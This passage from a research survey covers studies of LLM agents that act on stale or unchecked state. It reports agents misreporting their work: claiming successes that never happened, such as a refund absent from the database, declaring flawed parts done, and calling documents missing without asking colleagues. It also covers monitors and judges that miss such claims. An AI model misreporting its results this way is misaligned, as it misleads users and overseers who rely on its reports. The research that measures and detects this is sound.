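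Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The gain in correct answers may be due partly to advice from a more capable model, as well as to the checks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and fabrication fell by 6.9 points. The first version relied on simply asking the monitor whether an answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

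When tools returned shortened results, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 monitored runs with this fault. In the revenue run, there was no error that would have prompted the monitor to start reviewing, and adding up the same half of the rows gives 32,000 again. Checking an agent's claims against tool results can catch claims that the results don't support, but here the results were incomplete.

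### Claims of success compared with the database

An agent may report a success that never happened even when its tools work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. Advani calls this false success and measures it in published runs of two sets of test tasks.

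One set, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Its software compares the final database with the correct result. Of the 9,876 runs by eight models that Advani studied, 1,730 had failed. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". This method classified 616 of the failures (36%) as false successes, 753 as honest failures and the rest as ambiguous. A person who read 200 of the clearer cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

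The study labels a run a false success when the agent's message is confident and the final result is wrong. It does not directly compare each claim with the corresponding database entry. Suppose an agent cancels a booking against company policy, then tells the customer that the booking is cancelled. The message is true, but the run would probably count as a false success because the agent should not have cancelled the booking. The study therefore can't show in how many false successes the agent was wrong about the state of its environment.

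False successes made up 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures, but only 3% of telecoms failures, where the simulated customer could also check and change things. An independent check by the customer may discourage false claims. Advani presents this as a hypothesis because only one setting allowed such a check, and it differed from the others in other ways.

AppWorld, the other set, has agents carry out tasks in simulated shopping, payment, email and music apps. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, so its claim doesn't have to be inferred from its wording. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had an entry (75.8%). This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never recorded "fail". It also excludes runs that stopped without an entry. The two included designs had 1,042 of these, and if all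 of them failed, the share would drop to about 49%. For users, the more useful figure may be that these two designs were wrong about 71% of the time when they recorded "success".

Advani reports a range of 13% to 89% across models, but those extremes come from different tests. On tau2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, it ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, and in these runs it tended to reason that the requested action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. This evidence comes from only one model, but it suggests that more reasoning may not solve the problem.

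The AppWorld models in Advani's study, which also included GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, are now old. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 mostly newer models on a slightly altered version of AppWorld. Before they added any hazards, each model claimed success in between 45% and 98% of its failed runs. But newer models fail less often, so the last column below multiplies each model's failure rate by the share of its failures that it reported as successes.

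| Model | Tasks completed | False successes, as a share of failures | False successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 62% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 67% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.8% | 45% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.0% | 98% | 51% |

GPT-5.6 Terra was the most honest of the 16 about its failures, but its users would still encounter about four times as many false successes as users of Claude Fable 5.1.

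### Why transcripts mislead judges

A company could ask another language model to read each transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with several prompts, and scored them by how often they rated a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true success. The best result was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Giving judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not raise the best result.

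Confident closing messages explain part of this. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs. Both groups had failed, so a perfect judge would have shown no preference. But the messages can't explain all of it, because deleting them raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and deleting everything the agent wrote left it at 0.61.

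Simple classifiers based on how often particular words and word pairs appeared in a run did better. The main one scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Because the labels also depended on wording, Advani checked that the classifier was not just relearning the search phrases. Removing its 30 most important terms made almost no difference. But a classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored about 0.69 at best.

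Advani also reports that, when each method flags 10% of runs for a person to check, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison appears unfair because false successes seem to have been much more common in the judge's test. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false successes, and the other half were false alarms. The classifier therefore caught false successes in 5% of all runs. If that was 72% of the false successes, they made up about 7% of the runs in its test. The judge was right about 58% of the runs it flagged, and the same calculation puts the share in its test at about 45%. With that share, even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 do not depend on this share, so they are better evidence that the classifier outperformed the judge.

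The AppWorld comparison is even weaker because the test set contained only false successes and failures that the agents reported as failures. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but a judge that correctly labeled every run a failure would have scored 0.5. The classifier learned to separate two groups that the agents' own "success" and "fail" entries already separate. The test did not measure whether either method could tell false successes from real ones, which is what a company needs.

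Language model judges are more consistent when they have more evidence than the agent's account. Kaynar and colleagues found that two models agreed on the exact type of failure in 67% of runs, but in 94% when they only had to compare the final answer with the correct one. In an audit by Lia and Dipta, two models received the changes to the databases and the writes made in successful runs of the same task. Each agreed with the researchers' software at least 95% of the time.

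### Measuring before claiming

Agents sometimes make false claims because they never looked at the result. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested this in computer-aided design, where an agent writes code that builds a model of a mechanical part, and software can then measure the part exactly. The study used 13 tasks, such as a plate with four holes, and four language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-max. In each condition, every model attempted every task three times, for a total of 156 attempts.

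The researchers counted an attempt as a silent failure when the code produced a valid solid, the agent said it was done, and the part failed at least one check. In single attempts, the agent wrote its code without seeing the result. It said it was done in 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 of the 156 (14.1%) were silent failures.

In another condition, the harness ran the code and sent the agent measurements of the part, but not whether they met the specification, and the agent could then revise its code. If the agent said it was done while submitting new code, the harness rejected the claim until the agent had received measurements of that version. Silent failures fell to 5 in 156 (3.2%), and the number of correct parts rose from 100 to 121.

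The rule about claims seems to have mattered more than the measurements. Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the test with the same measurements but let the agent finish on unmeasured code. There were 14 silent failures, and only 100 parts were correct, no more than in single attempts. The increase from 5 silent failures to 14 could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and for two of the models the runs without the rule took place three months later. The effect on the claims was much clearer, with 96% right under the rule and 68% without it.

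An agent that looks at its result may still not act on what it sees. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, whose hole stopped halfway through. The measurements showed this, and the agent's final reply noted that the hole was half the required length, but it still declared the part done. A setup with a separate checking agent had similarly few silent failures (4 in 156), but it produced only 96 correct parts and sometimes withheld approval from good ones.

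After an engineering review, the researchers tightened their checks, which changed 18 of 519 earlier verdicts from pass to fail and revealed 17 silent failures that the grader had missed. One task, an L-shaped bracket, had a specification with two possible readings and produced 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three main conditions. Without it, the counts were 16 of 144 for single attempts and 2 of 144 with required measurement, so the gap did not depend on that task.

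### When an error hides whether a write took effect

Sometimes the agent knows that something went wrong but not what. In an AppWorld task, Lia and Dipta arranged for a necessary write to return a server error that did not show whether the write had gone through. As with the lost reply from the bank, the agent needs to check the state before deciding whether to repeat the write.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight co-workers. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the agent received an error. In one attempt, it checked its payments to Alex, found the $200 and moved on to the other seven people. In another, it started over without checking. Alex received $400, the account ran out of money, and the agent paid the last person from the user's card. Both attempts passed AppWorld's own test, which checked who had received payments and that each payment was $200,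 but not whether anyone had been paid twice.

The error counted as mishandled if the agent repeated a write that had already taken effect, or never retried one that had not. On average, the 16 models mishandled it in 49.7% of runs. The rates ranged from 11.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 12.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 77.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Nearly all of these mistakes were unnecessary repeats. In 41.3% of the mishandled runs, the repeat caused a second effect, such as a double payment. In 58.5%, the repeat did no further damage, usually because the app refused it. In the remaining 0.2%, the agent left a failed write undone. Agents evidently tend to treat an error as proof that nothing happened. Multiplying each model's two figures gives the share of runs with a real duplicate, which ranges from about 3% for GPT-6 Astra to about 30% for Qwen3.5 27B.

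These numbers understate how often agents retried without checking. If the write had not gone through, an immediate retry happened to be right, so the researchers did not count it as a mistake. The prompt may also have influenced the results, because it told agents to act entirely on their own and never ask anyone to confirm.

### Rates that cannot be pooled

The four main studies all measure some mismatch between what an agent assumed or reported and what happened, but they count different things.

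| Study | What counts as a failure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | A wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | All runs with a planned fault |
| Advani | A claim of success when the final state is wrong | Failed runs; on AppWorld, only those with a recorded claim |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | A valid part that the agent calls done but that fails a check | All attempts |
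| Lia and Dipta | Repeating a write that took effect, or never repeating one that did not | All runs with the planted error |

The definition of a silent failure can greatly change the measured rate. Of the 156 single design attempts, 56 failed. The agent claimed to be done in 55 of those 56, but Rodrigues and colleagues did not count 33 as silent because the code had not produced a valid solid. That left 22 silent failures, or 14% of all attempts. Advani's definition, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes, would give 98% for the same attempts. For the attempts where measurement was required, the two figures would be 3% and 14%.

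The studies also used different models. Those in Advani's AppWorld runs and the two Llama models tested by Kaynar and colleagues date from around 2024. The tau2-bench and design studies used more recent models, most of which already have successors. Of the four studies, only Lia and Dipta's includes leading models from autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Those two did far better than most when an error message indicated a problem. Kaynar and colleagues did not test them on shortened data, which gives no such warning.

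## Controlled tests with state that several programs share or divide

The experiments so far mostly tested one agent at a time, with an old memory or a faulty tool. When several programs write to the same files and databases, each can make the others' readings out of date, even if every tool works and every agent reasons well.

Suppose a configuration file sets a timeout of 30 seconds and a limit of 3 retries. One user asks agent A to raise the timeout to 60 seconds, and another asks agent B to raise the retry limit to 5.

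1. At 10:00, A reads the file and gets 30 and 3.
2. At 10:01, B reads the file and also gets 30 and 3.
3. At 10:02, A writes the whole file back with 60 and 3.
4. At 10:03, B writes the whole file back with 30 and 5.

Both writes succeeded, but B's erased A's change, so A's report that it had raised the timeout was true for only one minute. Database researchers call this a lost update. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. In the AWS outage, the slow program similarly overwrote a newer plan with an old one.

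If each agent had changed only its own line, both edits would have survived, but together they could still break the service if the lines depend on each other. Suppose the service breaks when the timeout multiplied by the retries exceeds 200. A calculates 60 × 3 = 180 and B calculates 30 × 5 = 150, so both make their edits, and the product becomes 60 × 5 = 300.

### How databases prevent this

A run is *serializable* if its outcome could have come from running the programs one at a time in some order. In the first example, either order leaves 60 and 5. With the limit of 200, whichever agent goes second sees that its change would break the service and leaves the file alone, so the acceptable outcomes are either 60 and 3 or 30 and 5. Lyu and colleagues apply this standard to agents, and also require each agent to have read what it would have read if the agents had run one at a time in that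 order.

*Two-phase locking* enforces serializability by making programs wait. A program takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it, and keeps its locks until it finishes, or "commits". Any number of programs can hold a shared lock on the same item, but an exclusive lock excludes all other programs. In the example, A and B both hold shared locks on the file, and each must wait for the other to release its lock before it can write. To break this deadlock, the database picks one agent, undoes its work and restarts it.

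*Optimistic concurrency control* lets programs run without waiting. The database keeps each program's writes in a private buffer and records what the program read. When the program tries to commit, the database checks whether another program has since changed anything it read. If not, the database publishes the writes. Otherwise it discards them and the program starts again. A would commit at 10:02, and B would fail at 10:03 and have to read the file again.

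*Snapshot isolation* is weaker. Each program reads the database as it stood when the program began, and its commit fails only if another program has since changed an item it is about to write. This prevents the lost update, because both agents write the same file. But if the timeout and the retries were separate records, A would write one and B the other, both commits would pass, and the service would break. A stricter version, serializable snapshot isolation, also checks what each program read.

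### Why slow programs make these methods expensive

A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, but an agent's equivalent can take minutes, most of which the model spends producing text. Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent using locks makes other programs wait all that time, and that a failed optimistic commit discards all the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Agents also search whole code repositories and list every service on a cluster, and reading so much gives other programs more chances to conflict with them.

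Suppose each file changes 0.02 times a minute on average, and an agent needs three minutes to finish a task. If it reads one file, the chance that a change forces it to start again is $1-e^{-0.06}$, or about 6%. If it reads 50 files, changes arrive once a minute on average, and the chance is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95%. The agent would then need about 20 attempts on average, which would take about an hour. A 10-millisecond transaction that read the same 50 files would fail only about once in 6,000 attempts. Many of the agent's restarts would also be unnecessary, because it may have barely used the file that changed.

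Both methods have other requirements that agents often can't meet. Optimistic control has to hold writes back until the commit, but a command to a live cluster takes effect at once, and the agent may need to see the effect before choosing its next step. Locking has to undo writes after a deadlock, but an agent can't undo a sent email. The database also needs a record of what the agent read. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier system that tried to reconstruct this record from network traffic and missed 74% of the reads in one set of coding tasks.

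A simpler approach is to give each agent its own files to edit, as Claude Code's agent teams are told to do. This would not have prevented the earlier case where two agents left a cluster with a trial copy of a faulty version. Those agents already wrote to different objects, and the failure came from what they had read.

### CoAgent: telling an agent what has changed

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, lets agents run at the same time but decides beforehand whose work counts as coming first. Say A ranks before B. When B reads an item, CoAgent includes any changes A has made so far. When A reads, CoAgent leaves out B's changes. Writes take effect immediately. If A changes an item after B has already changed it, CoAgent undoes B's write, applies A's and then reapplies B's. (If B's write simply replaced whatever was there, CoAgent skips A's, since B's would have covered it anyway.)

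A's writes can also make B's earlier reads stale. CoAgent then sends B a notification with the new value, and B's model decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. This is the main difference from the database methods, which must block or restart a program because they can't determine whether a conflict matters.

Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose A must set $x$ to half of $y$, B must set $y$ to half of $x$, and both numbers start at 8. If each agent is notified of the other's writes, every correction makes the other agent's last answer wrong. If A comes before B, only B is notified, so A sets $x$ to 4, B sets $y$ to 2, and both stop.

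Payments and emails can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them until every earlier agent has finished. It also requires a list of what each tool call will read and write. An ordinary command line doesn't provide one, so a separate agent builds tools that do, on request. This agent may inspect the system but not change it.

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing test sets and wrote a second task to conflict with each. They ran every pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They counted a run as correct if its outcome matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The last two columns below show a single run of the trial-copy case.

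| Method | Average speed compared with running one at a time | Time in the trial-copy case | Outcome of that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1× | 50.2 s | Right |
| Both at once, uncoordinated | About 1.5× | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 53.1 s | Right |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 63.7 s | Right |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 32.8 s | Right |

Uncoordinated agents were correct in 13% of all trials. Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, which used up nearly all the time saved by running two agents at once. Optimistic control forced 0.95 restarts per trial, and its token cost was 1.83 times that of running the agents one at a time. CoAgent's token cost was 1.15 times that of running them one at a time, and its accuracy was about five percentage points lower.

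In the trial-copy case, the copying agent had begun by surveying the whole cluster, so the optimistic method counted every repair by the other agent as a conflict. It made the copying agent start again, which discarded about 32 seconds of work. With CoAgent, the copying agent learned that the version it had copied was out of date and changed only that setting. It finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the other agent's write.

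These pairs were built to conflict, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary workloads. Agents that rarely use the same records would have far fewer deadlocks and restarts, and uncoordinated agents would do much better than 13%. The test also used only two agents at a time and one inexpensive model.

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's outcomes are serializable, assuming that an agent always responds correctly to a notification. In 5 of 100 trials, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. A notification leaves the old value in the context and adds the new one further down. The same arrangement led the two small models in Poikarayil and colleagues' study to give outdated answers. A stronger model may make fewer such mistakes, but CoAgent's guarantee, unlike a lock's, will still depend on the model's judgement.

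### A stale conclusion that never reaches the database

Locks and commit checks control what an agent writes to a database. An agent can also influence other agents by telling them its conclusions, and Khan's tests show how a stale reading can spread this way.

Khan defines a *stale generation* by three times. Agent $i$ reads an item, agent $j$ then changes it, and $i$ finishes its operation without having seen the change:

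$$\text{read}_i < \text{write}_j < \text{finish}_i.$$

The value that $i$ read must also differ from the one $j$ wrote. A snapshot alone can't prevent this, because it only guarantees that the value was correct when the agent read it. Something has to check the value again at the end.

Khan ran 900 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of three workloads and three ways of managing shared data. In the first workload, an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it. In the second, a planner finished before an executor began. In the third, a reporter wrote a support ticket, a triager read it and set a priority, and an engineer read both and wrote a solution. The table gives the percentage of sessions with a stale generation.

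| Data management | Editor and reviewer | Planner and executor | Support ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The 100% results from the design, since both agents had to read the document before either could write. None of these figures estimates how often stale generations happen in real use.

In the three sessions that make up the remaining 3%, the reporter wrote the ticket, the triager read it, and the reporter then wrote a second version. The triager passed the case on without writing anything to the shared store. Khan's version of snapshot isolation checked an agent's reads only when the agent had something to write, so it never checked the triager's.

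In a conventional database, this rule is usually reasonable. The database can treat the triager as having looked just before the second version arrived without contradicting its records. But the triager's conclusion had reached the engineer through the conversation, which the database had no record of. Khan recommends checking what every operation read, even if it wrote nothing. He shows, using proof-checking software, that this stricter rule prevents stale generations in his model of the system, while the ordinary rule does so only if every operation writes something. Even the stricter rule can't protect the engineer if the ticket changes just after the handover.

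A rate of 0% doesn't mean that the agents finished their work. In the editor-and-reviewer sessions, both locking and snapshot isolation prevented a stale write by discarding the reviewer's change every time, which would have left a user without the review they wanted.

Khan found that snapshot isolation added about 8% to token use in one workload and no measurable amount in the others. Locking raised the cost of a support-ticket session by about 60%, from about 0.32 to 0.52 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, locking cost up to 2.3 times as much as no protection. Khan concludes that protection is much cheaper than people assume. But discarding a conflicting change costs less than redoing it, so these results don't contradict the larger penalties in Lyu and colleagues' tests, where agents had to start again.

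A stale generation does not always lead to a worse decision. Khan checked whether fresh information would have changed an agent's decisions. The share that would have changed ranged from none, for an agent that worked independently of what it had read, to all, for an agent whose job was to assess what it had read.

### The gap between two tool calls

A database can run a check and a write as one step. Email, calendar and messaging services often don't offer this, so an agent checks the state in one tool call and acts in another, and the state can change in between. Security researchers call this weakness *time-of-check to time-of-use*, or TOCTOU. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured how often it appears in ordinary agent tasks.

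Their test set, TOCTOU-Bench, uses tasks from AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed tasks that tested a different kind of attack or needed only one tool call, leaving 66. They then examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand, and labelled the task vulnerable if one call read information that could change before a later call relied on it. They found 56 vulnerable tasks. An agent could act on outdated information in any of these, but often would not, because many of the facts would rarely change in the second or two between calls.

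Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with GPT-4o. The first used a model to rewrite the user's request, for example by asking the agent to confirm the current state immediately before acting. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66. They suggest the effect was small because the tasks were specific and left the agent few other ways to do them.

In the second defence, state monitoring, GPT-4o read the tool descriptions in advance and listed pairs of calls that could be vulnerable. Ordinary software then stopped the agent when one of those pairs came up. The defence detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's plans. Tool descriptions don't show whether the second call will depend on what the first one found, but the researchers could see this when they labelled the tasks by hand.

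The third defence combined a risky pair of calls into one tool, so the second call could run without waiting for the model to read the first result. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Lilienthal and Hong call the combined operation atomic, which normally means that nothing can come between its parts, but another program could still make a change in those 0.07 seconds. The method also works only when ordinary code can pass the first result to the second call, so it doesn't work if the model has to interpret an email first.

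Lilienthal and Hong report that with all three defences together, the share of executed runs containing vulnerabilities fell from 12% to 8%, or from eight runs to about five in 66 tasks. They also labelled 55 of the 66 original plans (83%) as vulnerable by hand, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, and they don't explain the difference.

If the monitor detected 14% of about 55 vulnerable plans, it flagged about eight, which is 12% of 66. The 12% and 8% figures may therefore cover only the runs that the monitor flagged, and it missed about six in every seven vulnerable plans. In that case, the monitor gave three fewer warnings with the defences, which could easily be chance. Either way, the figures measure how often risky sequences of calls occurred, not how often runs acted on changed information.

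### Web pages that change before the click

A browser agent can have the same problem within a single action, because the page may change during the roughly ten seconds the model takes to choose what to click. In an example from *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an advertisement on the Forbes home page loads late and covers part of the area the agent meant to click.

The study tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the experiment and five real websites. In some cases the layout changed, so a different item occupied the same position. In others the layout stayed the same but a fact changed. For example, an agent with a $600 limit might see a price of $500 that rose to $700 before the agent clicked "buy". In the rest, the agent had to use something before it expired, such as a one-time password. An agent failed if the change caused it to click the wrong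 item, violate the user's condition or miss the deadline.

Seven of the agents, which click at screen coordinates, failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout cases and failed the remaining nine. These three select a named element in the page's code, so the click still goes to the right button if the button moves, and usually fails harmlessly if the button disappears. This doesn't help when the button is the same but the price beside it has changed.

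The researchers set their own pages to change after the agent viewed them and before it clicked. The results therefore show what happens when a page changes at that moment, but not how often this happens.

Jiang and colleagues' defence records every relevant change to the page's structure, text and layout from the moment the agent looks at it. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record. If the record shows a change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this defence to a sample agent published by OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. None of the failures recurred. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, since the agent still acted on its earlier view.

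The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers close this gap by letting an agent submit an action together with a condition, and carrying it out only if the condition still holds at that moment. (Choosing the right condition is a problem in itself.)

The defence prevents a wrong action but doesn't complete the task. An agent that cancelled every action would also have no failures by this measure. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can set off the alert. On a busy page, a user might get so many alerts that they turn the check off. And if a one-time password always expires before the model produces its next action, cancelling the late attempt will never log the user in.

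### Facts that a colleague holds

All these methods assume that the agent, or the software around it, can read the relevant fact. When only a colleague knows it, the agent has to ask that colleague.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent acted for its own person or organisation and had private documents, tools and passwords. It could find the other agents in a directory and message them, but could not see their files. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

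One of the 20 kinds of failure they describe is "confident false missing", where an agent declares a document unavailable although a colleague it never asked has it. In an antitrust case, the lead agent's memo listed an expert's report and a file of sales data as "not provided". One colleague had the report and another had the data, but the lead had contacted none of its three colleagues. In a zoning case, the lead wrote that nobody had supplied the text of the local rules, although the only other agent in the scenario had it.

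Each lead knew only that the document was not in its own folder, and could have sent one message to find out whether a colleague had it. In another run, a lead noticed that its assignment mentioned eight documents but its folder held only four, and asked a colleague whether it had the others.

Shekkizhar and colleagues give no rate for this failure, and say that their claims concern which failures occur rather than how often. They did find that lead agents were much more likely to contact colleagues when the task named the documents those colleagues held than when the agents had to notice for themselves that information was missing. The lead agents running on Codex sent no messages in 46 runs, and did not mention the other agents in the directory in any of them. The larger the team, the more often a lead that had asked for information submitted its work before everyone had replied.

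Asking a colleague is not always enough, because the colleague may be wrong too. In one run, the only agent with web access told its team that it had none after the system refused two requests from its built-in browsing tool. It never tried the command line, which had worked for another agent in the same kind of task. The researchers found no case of an agent checking a colleague's factual claim against a source. They relied partly on automated tagging, so they may have missed some, but such checks were clearly rare.

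An agent can also have the right information and fail to record it. In a simulated security incident, an analyst's evidence showed that the attack had come through one machine, but the lead had isolated another. The analyst objected, and the lead refused to change its target. The analyst described the conflict in its written account but entered the lead's machine in the field for the contained machine.

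The overall score often does not reflect these problems. The antitrust memo scored 0.75 out of 1 and the zoning report 0.91, because the scoring gave credit for what the lead had written from its own files. A client who read the memo or the report could reasonably conclude that the missing documents had never been available.

For each failure, Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest which part of the system to change. They distinguish the protocol, which governs how agents exchange messages, from the mechanism, which sets the rules of the shared task, such as an auction.

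| Failure | Where they suggest a remedy |
|---|---|
| Declaring a document missing without asking | Model |
| Never contacting a colleague who has needed material | Model or harness |
| Submitting work before a colleague has replied | Protocol or harness |
| Wrongly believing that it lacks a capability | Harness |
| Filing a record that disagrees with the other party's | Protocol |
| Never checking a colleague's claim | Model or mechanism |

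The paper also proposes that messages carry separate fields for what an agent can do, what it may disclose and where a fact came from. The paper did not test these remedies, but checks did take place where the task itself forced them, such as an automatic comparison of two results.

Requiring agents to always ask would have its own drawbacks. In the same study, agents often pasted whole private files into messages when a single fact was enough, and some buyers' agents revealed their spending limits to the seller. In one legal scenario, the lead said it contacted nobody because of confidentiality, although it could have asked its colleagues what they held without showing them its own memo.

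## Measurements of how confident agents are and how often they are right

If an agent re-reads a file or asks a colleague only when it is unsure, its confidence needs to match how often it is right. Researchers can test this by asking an agent how likely it is to succeed and comparing its answers with the results. Most such studies measure confidence about whole tasks, but an agent with a stale reading needs to know how likely one particular fact is to have changed.

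### Two ways to score confidence

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives 70%. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far it falls short. The researcher sorts $n$ estimates into groups of similar size, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of estimates $n_k$ in its group:

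$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_k - \text{success rate}_k\bigr|.$$

Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher estimates than failures. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

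Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It estimates a 95% chance of success on five of them and completes four. It estimates 60% on the other five and fails them all. Of the 24 possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher estimate in 20 and the same estimate in 4. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. But the agent was overconfident by 15 percentage points on the first five tasks and 60 on the others, so its ECE is 0.375. Replacing every 95% estimate with 80% and every 60% estimate with zero would reduce the ECE to zero without changing the ranking.

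An agent that gave all ten tasks a 40% chance of success, and succeeded at four, would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that a constant estimate like this can be calibrated but useless for choosing which tasks to check.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of a software project. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, when it could read the task and the existing code, and afterwards, when it could also read the finished change. It had read-only access, so it couldn't see test results.

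| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Before the work, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish one task from another.

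All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better when made before the work than after it, although the models had less information at that point. With 100 tasks, these differences could easily be chance. Claude scored 0.64 before the work (95% interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after it (0.42 to 0.67). If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier estimate one time in eight.

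Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the model more confident. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and listed the lack of a reference for the exact name the browser's engine used as the biggest risk. After reading the change, it estimated 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the change failed.

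Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three quarters was done, which was below its actual success rate. But confidence fell by similar amounts in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so it was a poor guide to which ones to abandon.

The researchers also asked the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues call this the best-calibrated approach. That is true if only the estimates made before and after the work are compared, but both models had a lower ECE, 0.19, at one of the checkpoints during the work.

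Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates almost equally for successes (11 points) and failures (12 points). A statistical correction to the ordinary estimates did better, with an ECE of 0.01. The other two models' estimates fell more for failures than for successes, as they should, but again the difference could be due to chance.

### Why early confidence in a search predicts little

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' confidence throughout each task. Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered 646 difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages. Each model tried every question eight times and stated its confidence at each step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts went on to succeed. No measure of uncertainty tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point. By the end,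 average confidence had fallen to 65%, and the AUROC of stated confidence had risen to 0.85.

The agents were still overconfident at the end. The ECE was 0.46 halfway through and 0.34 at completion, and each value almost exactly equaled the gap between average confidence and the success rate at that point. This happens only when confidence is too high in practically every group. Like the agent with ten tasks, these agents ranked their finished answers well but were overconfident throughout.

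Li and colleagues attribute the weak early estimates to agents changing direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, but dropped that line of search and tried the Nobel Prize. It then combined the two clues, found the right man and finished at 95% confidence.

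On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of attempts contained at least one change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 before the last change of direction and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. By then the agent had also seen more evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing direction.

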